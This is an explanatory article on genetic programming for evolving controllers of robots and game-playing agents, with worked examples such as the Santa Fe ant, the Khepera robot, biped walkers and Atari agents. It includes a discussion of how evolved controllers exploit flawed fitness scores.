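# Genetic programming for evolving controllers of autonomous agents, and how it fails

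## What it means to evolve a controller

Genetic programming (GP) produces computer programs by breeding them. It starts with a population of random programs, runs and scores each one, and makes new programs by recombining and altering those that scored well. People have applied GP to curve fitting, finance, engineering design and software repair. Since the early 1990s, they have also used it to evolve programs that control robots and simulated creatures. Such a program must repeatedly select what a body does next.

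### A robot, a program and a score

The Khepera, a Swiss research robot that appears often in this literature, is a disc 55 mm across and 30 mm high. Eight infrared sensors measure how close nearby objects are and how bright the surroundings are, and two motors drive the wheels. Software reads the sensors, computes a speed for each motor and sends the two speeds out. The robot moves a little, the sensors give new readings, and the loop starts again, many times a second. Pilat and Oppacher, in *Evolution of Khepera Robotic Controllers with Hierarchical Genetic Programming Techniques*, wrote the whole job as a single function:

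f(s0, s1, s2, s3, s4, s5, s6, s7) = {m1, m2}

Here s0 to s7 are the proximity readings and m1 and m2 are the motor speeds. In this simplest form the robot has no map, plan or memory. Its behavior comes from applying the function repeatedly, and each output changes the next readings. Because of this feedback, one can judge the function only by letting it drive the robot, not by checking one output at a time as with a program that sorts a list.

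An agent, such as a robot, is a physical or simulated body that repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them. Its controller is the program that turns its sensor readings into actions. Evolving a controller means keeping a population of candidates, trying each one in the agent's body, and using the better ones as parents of new candidates. One round of trying and replacing candidates is called a generation.

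"Better" needs a definition that a computer can apply, and the fitness function supplies it: a rule that turns an agent's performance in its trials into the score used for selection. For obstacle avoidance, Pilat and Oppacher used a rule of this form:

score = 10 × (|m1| + |m2| − |m1 − m2|) − (s0 + s1 + … + s7)

If both wheels run forward at speed 5, the first bracket equals 10. If one wheel runs at 5 and the other at −5, the robot spins on the spot and the bracket equals 0. The second bracket grows as objects get closer, and the rule subtracts it, so a high score goes to a robot that moves fast and straight while keeping clear of walls. Pilat and Oppacher call the two halves pleasure and pain, and they chose the weight of 10 through tuning experiments. The formula doesn't specify when or which way to turn, so any steering has to evolve.

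The formula also needs numbers to work on. The evaluator is everything that produces the score: the simulator or test rig, the trial conditions and the scoring code. In Pilat and Oppacher's set-up, the simulator adds noise to imitate a real environment, and the robot does not return to a starting position before the next candidate takes over. A program that starts with the robot in a tight corner faces a harder test than one that starts with it in the open. The same program can therefore earn different scores on different occasions, and selection acts on those scores even though they partly reflect luck.

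All of this would hold for any evolved controller. What distinguishes GP is that the individual, the thing that lives or dies by its score, is an executable program, usually of variable size. The designer chooses a primitive set, meaning the functions and terminals (sensor readings, constants, actions) from which programs may be built. Pilat and Oppacher's contained arithmetic, some operations on bits, a test called IFLTE ("if less than or equal"), the sensor readings, and whole numbers from 0 to 8191. An invented fragment from a population of this kind might set the left motor with

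IFLTE(s3, 200, 8, 0 − 5)

which means: if sensor s3, at the front right, reads 200 or less, run the left wheel at 8, and otherwise run it at −5. With the right wheel still going forward, the robot swings left, away from whatever is in front of s3. A variant might have another sensor in place of s3, or a whole calculation in place of the number 200. The variants can differ in structure and length as well as in their numbers.

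### Neighbouring methods

A conventional genetic algorithm runs the same cycle of scoring and breeding on strings of fixed length, such as a list of twenty parameters for a controller somebody has already designed. The search can change the parameters but cannot add a new one. Neuroevolution evolves the weights or structure of a neural network, which consists of numerical connections and contains no explicit tests or instructions. Elmenreich (2007), in *Genetic Evolution of a Neural Network for the Autonomous Control*, used neuroevolution for a four-wheeled robot, and neural networks were the usual choice in the evolutionary robotics of the 1990s. These distinctions matter when weighing evidence about GP, because many of the best-known stories about evolved agents that cheated involve neural networks or evolved bodies and did not use GP.

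Reinforcement learning also differs from GP in that it typically improves one controller through that controller's own experience, estimating which actions were responsible for a good or bad outcome. Michie (1982) describes an early relative, BOXES, a program that balanced a pole on a motorised cart by making 20 left-or-right decisions a second. At first it made them at random and kept the pole up for seconds. After learning by trial and error (a human tutor could also show it what to do), it went half an hour or more without a failure. GP ordinarily doesn't evaluate single decisions. It scores a controller on its whole trial, and a program that scores poorly is likely to disappear from the population, along with any good decisions it made. The boundary is not sharp, since both methods learn from a number that somebody has to define, and both suffer if that number is badly chosen.

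### From Friedberg's machine to a real robot

Attempts to produce programs by trial and error are much older than the name "genetic programming". In the summer of 1957 Friedberg, at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, used an IBM 704 to simulate an imaginary computer called Herman, a "Teacher" and a "Learner". Herman ran programs of 64 instructions. The procedure tried many programs and increasingly used, at each location, the instruction most often associated with success. The tasks were tiny, such as computing the logical AND of two bits and storing the answer in a given place.

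Friedberg's 1958 paper reported "limited success", a fair, perhaps generous, description. The first successful trial came after several hundred thousand failures, and the machine took roughly a thousand times longer than blind chance should have needed. In a second paper, *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) changed the procedure in several ways and compared the machine with others that had no scoring mechanism. They concluded that grading individual instructions can aid learning. But even with the changes and some useful instructions planted at the start, the machine improved only to slightly worse than chance.

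The difficulty was that Friedberg scored instructions location by location. An instruction such as "copy the bit in location 9" helps only if other instructions have put the right bit there and will use the copy afterwards. Credit belongs to groups of instructions that work together, and scoring each location separately breaks those groups up.

Cramer (1985) designed two small programming languages for evolution, the second of which can keep pieces of calculation whole during crossover (making a new program by swapping parts of two parents). In the first, JB, a program was a list of statements that could call other statements, and crossover worked badly on it. The second, TB, wrote each called statement out in full at the point of the call, which gave the program the shape of a tree. Crossover could then swap complete branches, each of which is a complete piece of calculation. With TB, Cramer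 evolved programs that multiply two numbers, 72% more often than in a control sample. The task and the result were modest, but tree-shaped programs and the swapping of subtrees became the standard form of GP. Cramer also used the score to limit program size and cut off programs that ran too long, precautions that later users of GP have also had to take.

The book that established the field, Koza's *Genetic Programming* (1992), came seven years later. In more than 800 pages, Koza applied the method to problems from many areas to argue that one procedure could work for all of them. Around the same time, he evolved a wall-following program for a simulated mobile robot. The program used the subsumption architecture, which organises a robot's software in layers, where a higher layer can override the ones below it.

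Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, designed that architecture. According to Pilat and Oppacher, he introduced the idea of using artificial life techniques to evolve robot programs and thought GP was a promising candidate, though he presented no experimental results. He also warned that a program evolved in simulation would probably fail on a physical robot, because real sensors and motors do not behave like simulated ones. To compete with hand-written robot software, he argued, evolved programs would have to be ten to a hundred times more complex than any yet reported.

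Running the evolution on the physical robot avoids the first objection, but it takes a long time. At typical values of 1,000 candidates per generation, 50 generations and one minute of driving per candidate, the robot would have to drive continuously for about 35 days, even without interruptions such as worn-out batteries or a bumped table.

Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf showed that evolving a controller could take far fewer resources. In *An On-Line Method to Evolve Behavior and to Control a Miniature Robot* (1996), they evolved machine code directly on a real Khepera robot, which saved time and memory, and obtained obstacle avoidance and object following in two physical environments. *Real Time Control of a Khepera Robot using Genetic Programming* (Nordin and Banzhaf, 1997) covers two schemes in more detail and describes the work as the first attempt, to their knowledge, to control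 a real robot with a GP-based method. In the first scheme, the robot learned as it drove, so it could learn no faster than its surroundings responded. The second scheme stored past experiences in memory and learned from those. This made the algorithm more than 2,000 times faster, and obstacle avoidance emerged about 40 times sooner, in a minute and a half, so the first scheme must have needed about an hour.

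This is good evidence that GP on a physical robot is practical for small reactive tasks. It does not address Brooks's point about scale, because avoiding obstacles with eight sensors and two motors requires only a small program, which a competent programmer could write in an afternoon.

### Stating the goal and leaving out the method

One reason to evolve a controller is that hand-written ones, according to Elmenreich, tend to be brittle, need fine-tuning for one particular robot, and are hard to reuse with a different sensor. If the robot changes, the designer of an evolved controller can, in principle, run the evolution again on the new version.

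The larger attraction is that the designer needs to know little about the solution. Matellán (1998) describes a robot whose rules for moving around came from GP. The experimenters fixed the number of sensors and motors, the range of each, and the intervals into which the sensor ranges were divided. They left the relation between sensors and motors to be evolved. Pilat and Oppacher changed a task from avoiding obstacles to avoiding light by editing one line of the fitness function, replacing the proximity readings with light readings (with an adjustment, because on the Khepera a low light reading means a bright light). They kept the part that rewarded driving fast and straight. Friedberg had wanted something of the sort from the beginning. In January 1958 The Harvard Crimson quoted him on the need for a machine that can "do things without being told precisely how".

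People also like GP because it produces code. An engineer can trace the fragment with s3 above and see what makes the robot turn, which is much harder with a neural network's few hundred connection weights. This advantage varies in practice, because evolved programs often contain long stretches that do nothing, and Nordin and Banzhaf's programs are in machine code, which takes specialist knowledge to read. Their machine code is small, though, and they report that the GP algorithm itself is compact enough to run on the robot's own microcontroller.

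If the fitness function is the only statement of the task, a mistake in it makes evolution select controllers for the wrong task. Suppose a designer wants a robot to explore a building and scores each controller by how many times the wheels turn. A controller that pushes the robot against a wall on a polished floor, with its wheels slipping at full speed, will score higher than one that slows down for corners and doorways, even though the robot explores nothing.

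This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated measure without doing the intended task. The term doesn't cover a robot that blunders into walls and scores badly, which has simply failed, or one that explores the building by an unexpected route, which has succeeded. The designer's intent isn't written in the program or the evaluator, so a person usually has to watch the behaviour to tell these cases apart. "Gaming" doesn't imply cunning either. The wheel-slipping controller is a short program that happened to score well, and it contains no representation of the designer's wishes that it could be evading.

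Goodhart's law explains why such cases are to be expected. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the example, wheel turns are a sensible measure at first, because among controllers not yet selected by score, those that turn the wheels more also cover more floor. Selection then takes the highest scorers out of hundreds or thousands of candidates and breeds from them, repeating this for dozens of generations. This favours whatever raises the count, and past a certain point slipping the wheels raises it more easily than finding the way through a door. By then the procedure has discarded the controllers for which a higher score meant more floor covered.

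## How genetic programming works, step by step

The standard teaching example in GP is an artificial ant that collects food on a grid, a problem small enough to follow by hand. Jefferson, Collins and colleagues designed the task, which they named "tracker" in *The Genesys System*. They solved it with a genetic algorithm that evolved 453-bit strings, each describing a controller with up to 32 internal states. Koza used the same task in *Evolution and Co-Evolution of Computer Programs to Control Independently-Acting Agents* to show that GP could evolve the ant's controller as a program.

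### The ant, the trail and a first program

The grid has 32 by 32 cells and wraps round, so an ant that walks off one edge reappears on the opposite edge. Food lies in 89 cells along a winding path called the Santa Fe trail. The path is unbroken at first but later has gaps of one or two cells, and up to three at some corners. The ant starts in the top left corner facing east, senses only the cell in front of it, and has 400 time steps. It eats food by moving onto it, and its score is the number of pieces eaten.

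The primitive set has five members:

| Primitive | Arguments | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| IF-FOOD-AHEAD | 2 | Runs the first argument if the cell ahead holds food, otherwise the second |
| PROGN | 2 or more | Runs its arguments in order |
| MOVE | none | Takes the ant one cell forward |
| LEFT | none | Turns the ant 90 degrees left |
| RIGHT | none | Turns the ant 90 degrees right |

Koza called some of these IF-SENSOR, ADVANCE and TURN-LEFT, and PROGN comes from the programming language Lisp. The ant has no map or coordinates and cannot store numbers. Only its position, the direction it faces, the remaining food and its place in the program carry over from one step to the next.

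A program made from these primitives has the shape of a tree. Functions, which take arguments, sit at the branching points, and terminals sit at the tips:

```
IF-FOOD-AHEAD
├── MOVE
└── RIGHT
```

Written on one line in Lisp style, the same program is (IF-FOOD-AHEAD MOVE RIGHT). Each run produces a single move or turn, so the evaluator has to run the program repeatedly. In HeuristicLab, an optimisation package, the scoring code for the ant resets the grid, places the ant at (0,0) facing east, calls the program repeatedly until the ant has used 400 steps, and returns the amount of food eaten.

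*Artificial Ant Problem*, a worked example for the Python library DEAP-ER, includes a map with food in the three cells east of the start and then in a line running south. The trace below gives positions as (column, row), counting from 0. Each move or turn takes one step, and sensing takes none.

| Steps | What the ant does | Position and heading afterwards | Food eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Senses food each time and moves | (3,0), east | 3 |
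| 4 | Senses no food, turns right | (3,0), south | 3 |
| 5–9 | Moves five times | (3,5), south | 8 |
| 10–12 | Turns right three times before it senses food again | (3,5), east | 8 |
| 13–15 | Moves three times | (6,5), east | 11 |
| 16–400 | Turns right on every step | (6,5) | 11 |

This ant moves forward only when it senses food, so it never gets past the first gap in the food trail. It spins in place for 385 steps and scores 11 out of 89.

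### The loop

GP gets from programs like this one to better ones by the following procedure:

```
create N random programs from the primitive set
repeat:
    run every program in its trials and record its score
    if a program scores 89, or this is the last generation: stop
    start an empty new population
    until the new population holds N programs:
        pick an operation at random: crossover, mutation or copying
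        choose one parent by score (two for crossover)
        add the resulting program or programs to the new population
    replace the old population with the new one
return the best program found
```

*A Genetic Programming Tutorial* lists five things the user must choose before a run can start: the terminals, the functions, the fitness measure, the settings for the run (such as the population size), and the rule for stopping and picking a result. The terminals and functions determine which programs can exist.

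### Random beginnings

To build a random tree, the computer picks a primitive for the root. If it picks a function, it picks a primitive for each argument, and repeats this until every branch ends in a terminal. At a set depth it can pick only terminals, which stops the tree from growing for ever. Koza set this depth at 4 for the first generation of ants.

There are two common ways to pick primitives. The "full" method chooses only functions until it reaches the depth limit, so every branch is equally deep. The "grow" method chooses from the whole primitive set, so some branches stop early and the trees vary more in shape. Koza later combined the two in ramped half-and-half, which makes half the population by each method over a range of depth limits.

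The number of possible programs rises very fast with depth. Suppose PROGN takes exactly two arguments. Then there are three programs of depth 0, the bare terminals. Any larger program has one of two functions at its root and a shallower program in each of the two argument places, so the number of programs up to depth d is

n(d) = 3 + 2 × n(d − 1)²

This gives 21 programs up to depth 1, 885 up to depth 2, 1,566,453 up to depth 3, and nearly five trillion up to depth 4. Many of them behave identically, and a great many perform very badly. Any program without MOVE scores 0. The program MOVE alone circles the top row repeatedly and scores 3. Evolution can start without any good programs, as long as some in the first generation score higher than others, so that selection can favor them.

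### Choosing parents

For the ant, Koza used fitness-proportionate selection, in which a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. An ant that eats 22 pieces of food has twice the chance of one that eats 11. If one program scores far above the rest, its offspring can crowd out all the others in the next generation. When all the scores are close together, this method hardly favours the better programs.

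Tournament selection, now the most common selection method in GP, avoids both problems by using only rank. The computer draws k programs at random from the population and makes the highest scorer among them a parent. A program that scores 13 beats one that scores 12 just as surely as a program that scores 89 would.

How strongly does this favour good programs? Take the best fraction q of the population, for instance the best tenth. A single random draw misses that group with probability 1 − q. All k draws miss it with probability (1 − q)^k, and only then does the winner come from outside the group. So the probability that a parent comes from the best fraction q is

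P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

For q = 0.1 and k = 7, 0.9 to the seventh power is about 0.48, which makes P about 0.52. The best tenth of the population supplies roughly half the parents. Other tournament sizes give:

| Tournament size k | Share of parents from the best tenth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 20 | 88% |

With a tournament size of k = 1, parents are chosen at random. As k rises, fewer programs become parents. In a population of 1,000, the best program wins about 7 of every 1,000 tournaments when k is 7, and about 95 when k is 100. With a large k, scores tend to rise quickly at first, but the population soon consists of near-copies of a few ancestors, and swapping parts between near-copies produces little that is new. A smaller k gives a mediocre program with one useful branch a better chance of becoming a parent. Even at k = 7 that chance is small, since the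 worse half of the population supplies fewer than one parent in a hundred. If scores depend partly on luck, as they did for Pilat and Oppacher's Khepera, a large k also favours programs that scored well by luck.

*Learning Task Execution Hierarchies for Redundant Robots* (Adami, Synodinos and colleagues, 2025) uses tournaments of size k = 2, which apply the least selection pressure of any tournament with competition. The method evolves the priority order of the tasks that a two-armed mobile robot pursues at once, such as reaching a target while avoiding obstacles. It pairs up the candidates, discards the worse of each pair, and refills the population by crossover and mutation.

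### Crossover

In subtree crossover, the computer picks a random point in each of two parents and swaps the branches that start at those points. In this example, parent A is the spinning ant from the trace. Parent B is another invented program, which eats seven pieces of food and then circles a block of four cells forever.

```
BEFORE

Parent A (score 11)         Parent B (score 7)

IF-FOOD-AHEAD               PROGN
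├── MOVE                    ├── PROGN          <-- cut
└── RIGHT      <-- cut      │   ├── RIGHT
                            │   ├── IF-FOOD-AHEAD
                            │   │   ├── MOVE
                            │   │   └── LEFT
                            │   └── MOVE
                            └── LEFT

AFTER

Child 1 (score 24)          Child 2 (score 0)

IF-FOOD-AHEAD               PROGN
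├── MOVE                    ├── RIGHT
└── PROGN                   └── LEFT
    ├── RIGHT
    ├── IF-FOOD-AHEAD
    │   ├── MOVE
    │   └── LEFT
    └── MOVE
```

Child 2 turns right, then left, and stays where it is. When Child 1 senses no food ahead, it turns right to check there. If it finds food, it moves onto it; if not, it turns back to its original direction. Either way, it then takes a step forward, so a gap no longer stops it.

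The computer chose the cuts without regard to what the branches do, so any improvement at this step is due to chance. The next round of scoring will measure how well each child performs. Koza's version keeps both children, while many other implementations keep only one.

In a tree where every function has at least two arguments, more than half the nodes are terminals, so choosing cutting points uniformly at random would mostly swap single actions. Koza therefore had the computer choose a function 90% of the time and a terminal 10%. He also capped the depth of children at 15 to guard against bloat, which is growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness.

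### Why any branch fits anywhere

The swap worked because IF-FOOD-AHEAD can run anything as its second argument, whether a single turn or a whole sequence. This property, called closure, requires every function in the primitive set to accept, as any of its arguments, whatever any other function or terminal returns. Without it, crossover would produce mostly broken programs. Langdon and Qureshi, in a survey of genetic programming, note that attempts to breed FORTRAN source text while ignoring its syntax fail because the offspring are very unlikely to compile or run.

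The first of closure's two requirements is that types match, so that a function expecting a number never receives a true-or-false value. The ant's program automatically meets this requirement because its primitives act on the ant and pass no values to one another. Pilat and Oppacher met it with IFLTE, which compares two numbers and returns a third, so true and false never appear as values in the program. Some other systems label each branch with its type and allow swaps only between branches of the same type.

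The second part is that no combination may crash. An evolved formula will sooner or later divide by zero, so GP systems commonly use a "protected" division that returns 1 in that case. A designer can also make a robot's forward command do nothing when a wall is in the way. The ant needs no such rule because its grid wraps round, so there is always a cell ahead. An alternative is to let programs crash and give them a terrible score, but if most of the population crashes, most of it gets the same score and selection has few differences to act on.

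Programs evolve under these safety rules. If driving at a wall has no effect, a program that does it only wastes time, whereas a real robot might break its bumper.

Closure guarantees that programs run, but the primitive set must also be sufficient, meaning that some combination of its members solves the problem. For the ant, a set without MOVE would be insufficient because no program could score. LEFT is not essential because the ant can turn right three times instead, though this takes extra steps.

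### Mutation, copying and stopping

Mutation changes one parent. In subtree mutation, the computer picks a random point and replaces the branch there with a newly generated one. Suppose it picks the last MOVE in child 1 and happens to generate this branch:

```
PROGN
├── LEFT
├── IF-FOOD-AHEAD
│   ├── MOVE
│   └── RIGHT
└── MOVE
```

The ant now checks right and left before it steps forward, so it can follow bends in both directions and cross gaps. The ancestry given here is invented, but Koza's system did produce the resulting program. It appeared in generation 7 of one run and scored 89 out of 89.

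This ant's perfect score depends on when the evaluator checks the 400-step limit. In a trace over the standard map, counting each move and turn as a step, the ant reaches the last piece of food on step 402. Its last run through the program starts after step 398, so it gets full marks if the evaluator checks the limit only between runs. If the evaluator stopped it at step 400, it would score 88.

Point mutation is a smaller change, in which the computer replaces one primitive with another that takes the same number of arguments. It can still have a large effect. If the only LEFT in child 1 becomes RIGHT, the ant turns back on itself at the trail's second bend, shuttles between two cells for the rest of the trial, and scores 8 instead of 24.

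Copying puts a parent into the next generation unchanged, so good programs can survive while their offspring are tested. Many systems always copy the best program or two, a practice called elitism. Koza made 90% of each new generation of ant programs by crossover and 10% by copying, and used no mutation. Other settings work too. DEAP-ER's example uses a crossover probability of 0.5 and a mutation probability of 0.1, with 300 programs and 40 generations.

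The run stops when a program reaches the target score or the generations run out. For many robot tasks nobody knows the highest possible score, so the designer needs some other sign that the search has finished. Adami and colleagues stopped when the surviving candidates had become almost identical, which shows that the search has settled, though possibly on something mediocre.

### Selection acts on the score alone

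Child 1 wins any tournament against parent A, although someone watching the two might well prefer parent A, which follows the trail as far as the first gap. Child 1 can't check to its left, so at the trail's second bend it walks straight on into open ground. It then wraps round the grid several times and runs into later stretches of the trail from the side. It gets only the first 8 of its 24 pieces of food by following the trail from the start.

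The algorithm receives only one number per program and never compares the program with what the designer had in mind. For the ant, this number is the amount of food eaten, with no record of the route. The scoring code doesn't test whether the ant follows the trail, even if the designer thinks of the task that way. A program could therefore score 89 without ever sensing food. For example, the trail takes 143 moves and 21 turns from start to finish, and a fixed list of those 164 actions would collect all the food on this grid but be useless on another.

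The gap between the two descriptions of the task also affected how well the search worked, because the designer's wish for a trail-follower could influence the search only through the score. When Langdon changed the scoring so that the ant had to cover the trail in roughly the right order, a simple GP system performed about three times better, probably because programs like child 1 scored lower and took up fewer places among the parents.

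### What a run costs

Breeding programs takes a computer very little time. Nearly all the cost lies in running them to get their scores. If a population has N programs, a run lasts G generations, each program gets C trials, and one trial takes time t, then with one trial at a time the run takes about

T = N × G × C × t

For the ant, C is 1 because the trail and starting position never change and chance plays no part in a trial, so a second trial would give the same score. Koza's standard run had 1,000 programs in each of 51 generations, counting the random first one, for a total of at most 51,000 trials.

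One run may not be enough. Koza carried out 111 runs of this size, and 43% of them found a perfect ant; the problem is notoriously hard to search for one with so few primitives. If a single run succeeds with probability p, then K independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. To bring that down to 1%, one needs

K = log(0.01) / log(1 − p)

With p = 0.43 this comes to about 8.2, which Koza rounded to 8 runs, or 408,000 programs. The 8 runs took about six hours on his workstation, or roughly 19 programs a second. Doubling the population to 2,000 raised the success rate to 67% and cut the number of runs to 4, but the total stayed at 408,000. A population of 4,000 raised the success rate to 81% but increased the total to 612,000.

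Jefferson and Collins's group used far more trials than Koza. They tested 65,536 candidates in each of 200 generations, about 13 million in all, which took some ten hours on a Connection Machine, a highly parallel supercomputer. The two trial counts aren't directly comparable, though, because their ants had only 200 steps and Koza's had 400.

On a physical robot, repeated trials soon make even a small population impractical. Testing 500 programs per generation for 50 generations, with ten 20-second trials per program from different starting places, would take 58 days. A simulator that runs a hundred times faster than real time reduces that to 14 hours, and shortening each trial to five seconds reduces it to three and a half hours.

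Designers are reluctant to shrink the population or run fewer generations, since that weakens the search. They can save time more easily by running fewer trials, making them shorter, or using a simpler simulator. But with fewer trials, the score depends more on luck. The score also won't reflect faults that appear after a minute if trials last five seconds, or faults that depend on physics the simulator leaves out.

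Faster computers have reduced this pressure but not removed it. Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*, included GP in a tool that helps people write tree-shaped robot programs, and found that simulating the robot was the main computing bottleneck. They ran several simulated robots in parallel and prioritized speed and repeatability over realistic physics. When a program ended early, their evaluator multiplied the score from its last moment by the remaining time instead of simulating the rest. The simulated gripper held objects with a temporary rigid joint instead of friction. This was reasonable for a study of how people use the tool, but it meant no program could lose points for a weak grip.

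Adami and colleagues divided the work differently. They did all the evolving in simulation, then ran the best result on the physical robot.

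## Forms a controller program can take

A tree suits the artificial ant because the ant does one thing at a time. It suits a walking robot less well, because a tree that calculates a number returns only one result, and a robot with 26 motors needs 26 at every step. A plain tree also can't store a number for the next step. Other forms of program handle these problems differently, and the choice of form affects what evolution can find and whether anyone can read the result.

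### Lists of register instructions

Linear genetic programming evolves a list of instructions that runs from top to bottom. Each instruction reads one or two registers (numbered storage places), performs an operation and writes the result to a register. Any number of registers can serve as outputs. Nordin and Banzhaf evolved machine code of this form for the Khepera.

Wolff, in *Evolution of Biped Locomotion using Linear Genetic Programming*, applied the method to a simulated two-legged robot about the size of a small person. It has 18 joints, some of which turn about two axes, and this gives it 26 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. Wolff stored each instruction as four whole numbers: two registers to read, an operation, and a register to write. One example program has nine instructions, of which these are the first three:

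| Stored numbers | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 55, 51, 3, 42 | r42 = r55 × r51 | Multiplies a sensor reading by the number in r51 |
| 18, 32, 6, 41 | if r18 > r32 | Skips the next line unless the joint angle in r18 exceeds the number in r32 |
| 61, 46, 3, 51 | r51 = r61 × r46 | Puts a new number in r51 |

The 3 stands for "multiply" and the 6 for "if greater than". A test doesn't write a result, so the 41 in the second row has no effect.

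Registers r0 to r25 hold the joint angles, r52 to r54 hold three constants, and r55 to r66 hold readings from motion sensors in the head and feet. The program can read these registers but not change them. It writes only to r26 to r51, one working register for each degree of freedom. Before each run, the control system copies the joint angles into these working registers. After the last instruction, a value above 0.12 in a working register turns the corresponding motor one way, a value below −0.12 turns it the other way, and a value in between turns it neither way. Wolff set the speed and maximum torque of the motors by hand, so the program controls only their directions. If no instruction writes to a motor's register, it still holds the joint's angle, which acts as the command.

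Two later lines of the example write to r37, and nothing reads r37 between them, so the earlier line has no effect. GP researchers call such code an intron.

Crossover picks two points in each parent and swaps the stretches between them, which may differ in length. Mutation changes a register, an operation or a constant. Instructions can run in any order, so closure requires little more than a safe division, which here returns 100 million when the divisor is zero.

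A linear program has memory if its working registers keep their values from one run to the next. Wolff's programs had no memory, because new joint angles overwrote the registers on each run. Their output could therefore vary over a stride only with the body's current position and motion.

Wolff at first rewarded the distance covered by the end of a 36-second trial. Once programs could keep the robot balanced, the best of them stood it still until the last moment and then threw it forward in a long leap. The robot would have fallen, but the trial was over. Wolff then changed the score to a sum over all 4,000 time steps of the forward positions of the two feet:

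F = Σ (x_right + x_left)

Under this rule, a robot that walks steadily to the 2-metre mark scores about 8,000, while one that stands still until 100 steps are left and then leaps to the same mark scores about 400. The simulator also ended a trial early if the robot fell, advanced too slowly or used up a fixed energy allowance. Adding the energy allowance got rid of a crab-like sideways walk and a slow drift caused by joints trembling back and forth.

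The best program from 60 runs moved the robot 1.93 m in 36 seconds. No program exceeded 0.054 m/s, roughly a twenty-fifth of normal human walking speed. The robot swung its hips, hardly bent its knees and took very short steps. Still, the programs evolved from random instructions, without a model of the body or an example gait. Wolff believed this was the first such result for a robot with so many degrees of freedom. Even the corrected score did not rank programs by how reliably they walked. The highest scorer, at 8,958, fell backwards at the end of its trial, while a program that scored about 5,600 kept the robot walking for more than 20 minutes.

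Wolff and Wahde, in a 2007 book chapter also called *Evolution of Biped Locomotion Using Linear Genetic Programming*, suggested that few of the possible lists of instructions produce smooth, rhythmic movement. They tried a second robot, with 14 degrees of freedom, in which the joint torques had to follow sine waves and the program only adjusted the waves. The wave settings carried over from one run to the next, which gave this controller a kind of memory. Most of these robots took one or a few long steps and then fell or stopped with the back foot stuck to the floor. When Wolff and Wahde penalised long steps, many robots walked on their toes instead.

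### Cartesian programs and Atari games

Cartesian genetic programming represents a program as a graph. Each individual is a row of nodes that each apply a function to the outputs of other nodes. Several nodes can use the same result, whereas a tree has to recalculate it in every branch that needs it. The name comes from the original version, which laid the nodes out on a grid.

*Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (Wilson, Luga and colleagues, 2018) used this form to play games from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of old console games commonly used to test controllers. The program receives the screen as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. It has one output for each action the game allows, up to 18, and takes the action with the highest output.

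Four numbers between 0 and 1 describe each node. Two select its inputs, one selects its function, and the last becomes a weight between −1 and 1. The functions include arithmetic, comparisons, averages and ways of cutting out part of a grid. Wilson and colleagues used 40 nodes and 18 outputs, so each individual is 4 × 40 + 18 = 178 numbers.

This length never changes, but the size of the working program does. Only nodes that connect to an output, directly or through other nodes, affect the result. Mutation can alter the other nodes without affecting the score, and a later mutation may connect them. Wilson and colleagues did not use crossover. Each generation had one parent and nine mutated copies, and a copy replaced the parent if it scored at least as well. Accepting ties lets the unconnected nodes keep changing. A run used 10,000 evaluations, or about 1,100 generations.

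A node can take its input from a node further along the row, which gives the program memory. The later node hasn't run yet in the current step, so its value comes from the previous step. A program could use such a link to compare the current screen with the previous one.

Wilson and colleagues tested the method on 61 games and describe many of the controllers as competitive with the best methods of the time, with less training. But a good Atari score doesn't always mean that a controller reacts to the game. They cite an earlier comparison of evolved neural networks in which controllers that saw the screen's pixels did best in only 5 of 61 games, while those given a fixed sequence of random noise did best in 7 because they had learned a series of moves that happened to work.

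### Tangled program graphs

Stephen Kelly and Malcolm Heywood also used Atari games to test tangled program graphs. *Tangled Program Graphs as an alternative to DRL-based control algorithms for UAVs* (2024) applies the method to drones and describes how it works. A graph contains teams of small programs, and each program leads either to an action or to another team. At each time step, every program in the starting team, called the root, reads the sensors and calculates a number called a bid. The program with the highest bid wins. If it leads to an action, the agent carries it out. If it leads to another team, the bidding starts again there. Teams off this route don't run, so even a large graph can be fast.

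The programs are short lists of register instructions. Evolution copies the better root teams and mutates the copies by adding or removing programs, altering their instructions, or changing where they lead. A new team can lead to an older one that does something useful. Each time step starts again at the root with the current readings, so the basic procedure keeps no record of the route taken at the previous step.

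According to Wilson and colleagues, graphs evolved for single Atari games rivalled human players in 6 of 20 games and outperformed neuroevolution. One graph could also learn three games with little loss of performance. In 2020, however, DeepMind's Agent57, which uses neural networks, beat the usual human reference score on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

In continuous control, the outputs are quantities such as joint torques. *Multi-Action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Vacher, Beuve and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier comparison on eight tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Linear and Cartesian programs matched or beat the best neural networks on tasks with three or fewer outputs, but the networks did better on tasks with more. The programs have the advantage of being smaller. Vacher and colleagues count over 100,000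 multiply-and-add operations in a standard network with two layers of 400 units.

The experiments use Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motorised joints. The simplest controller, called MAPLE, has one linear program for each joint. The graph version, MATPG, adds teams above several MAPLE controllers and switches between them by bidding. This extra structure had brought no gain on ordinary MuJoCo tasks, probably because those tasks require only one behaviour.

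Vacher and colleagues therefore built a course with five obstacles: a wall to climb, a low tunnel, a small maze that requires backing up, a jump, and stairs with holes. They trained MAPLE controllers on one obstacle at a time. For comparison, they trained neural networks on each obstacle five times with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning method.

| Obstacle | MAPLE trained on it | MAPLE trained without obstacles | SAC |
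|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 736 | 57 | No run succeeded |
| Tunnel | 1,280 | 51 | Learned it quickly |
| Maze | 662 | 98 | Usually needed over a million steps |
| Jump | 468 | 50 | One run in five succeeded |
| Stairs | 375 | 36 | Needed over a million steps |

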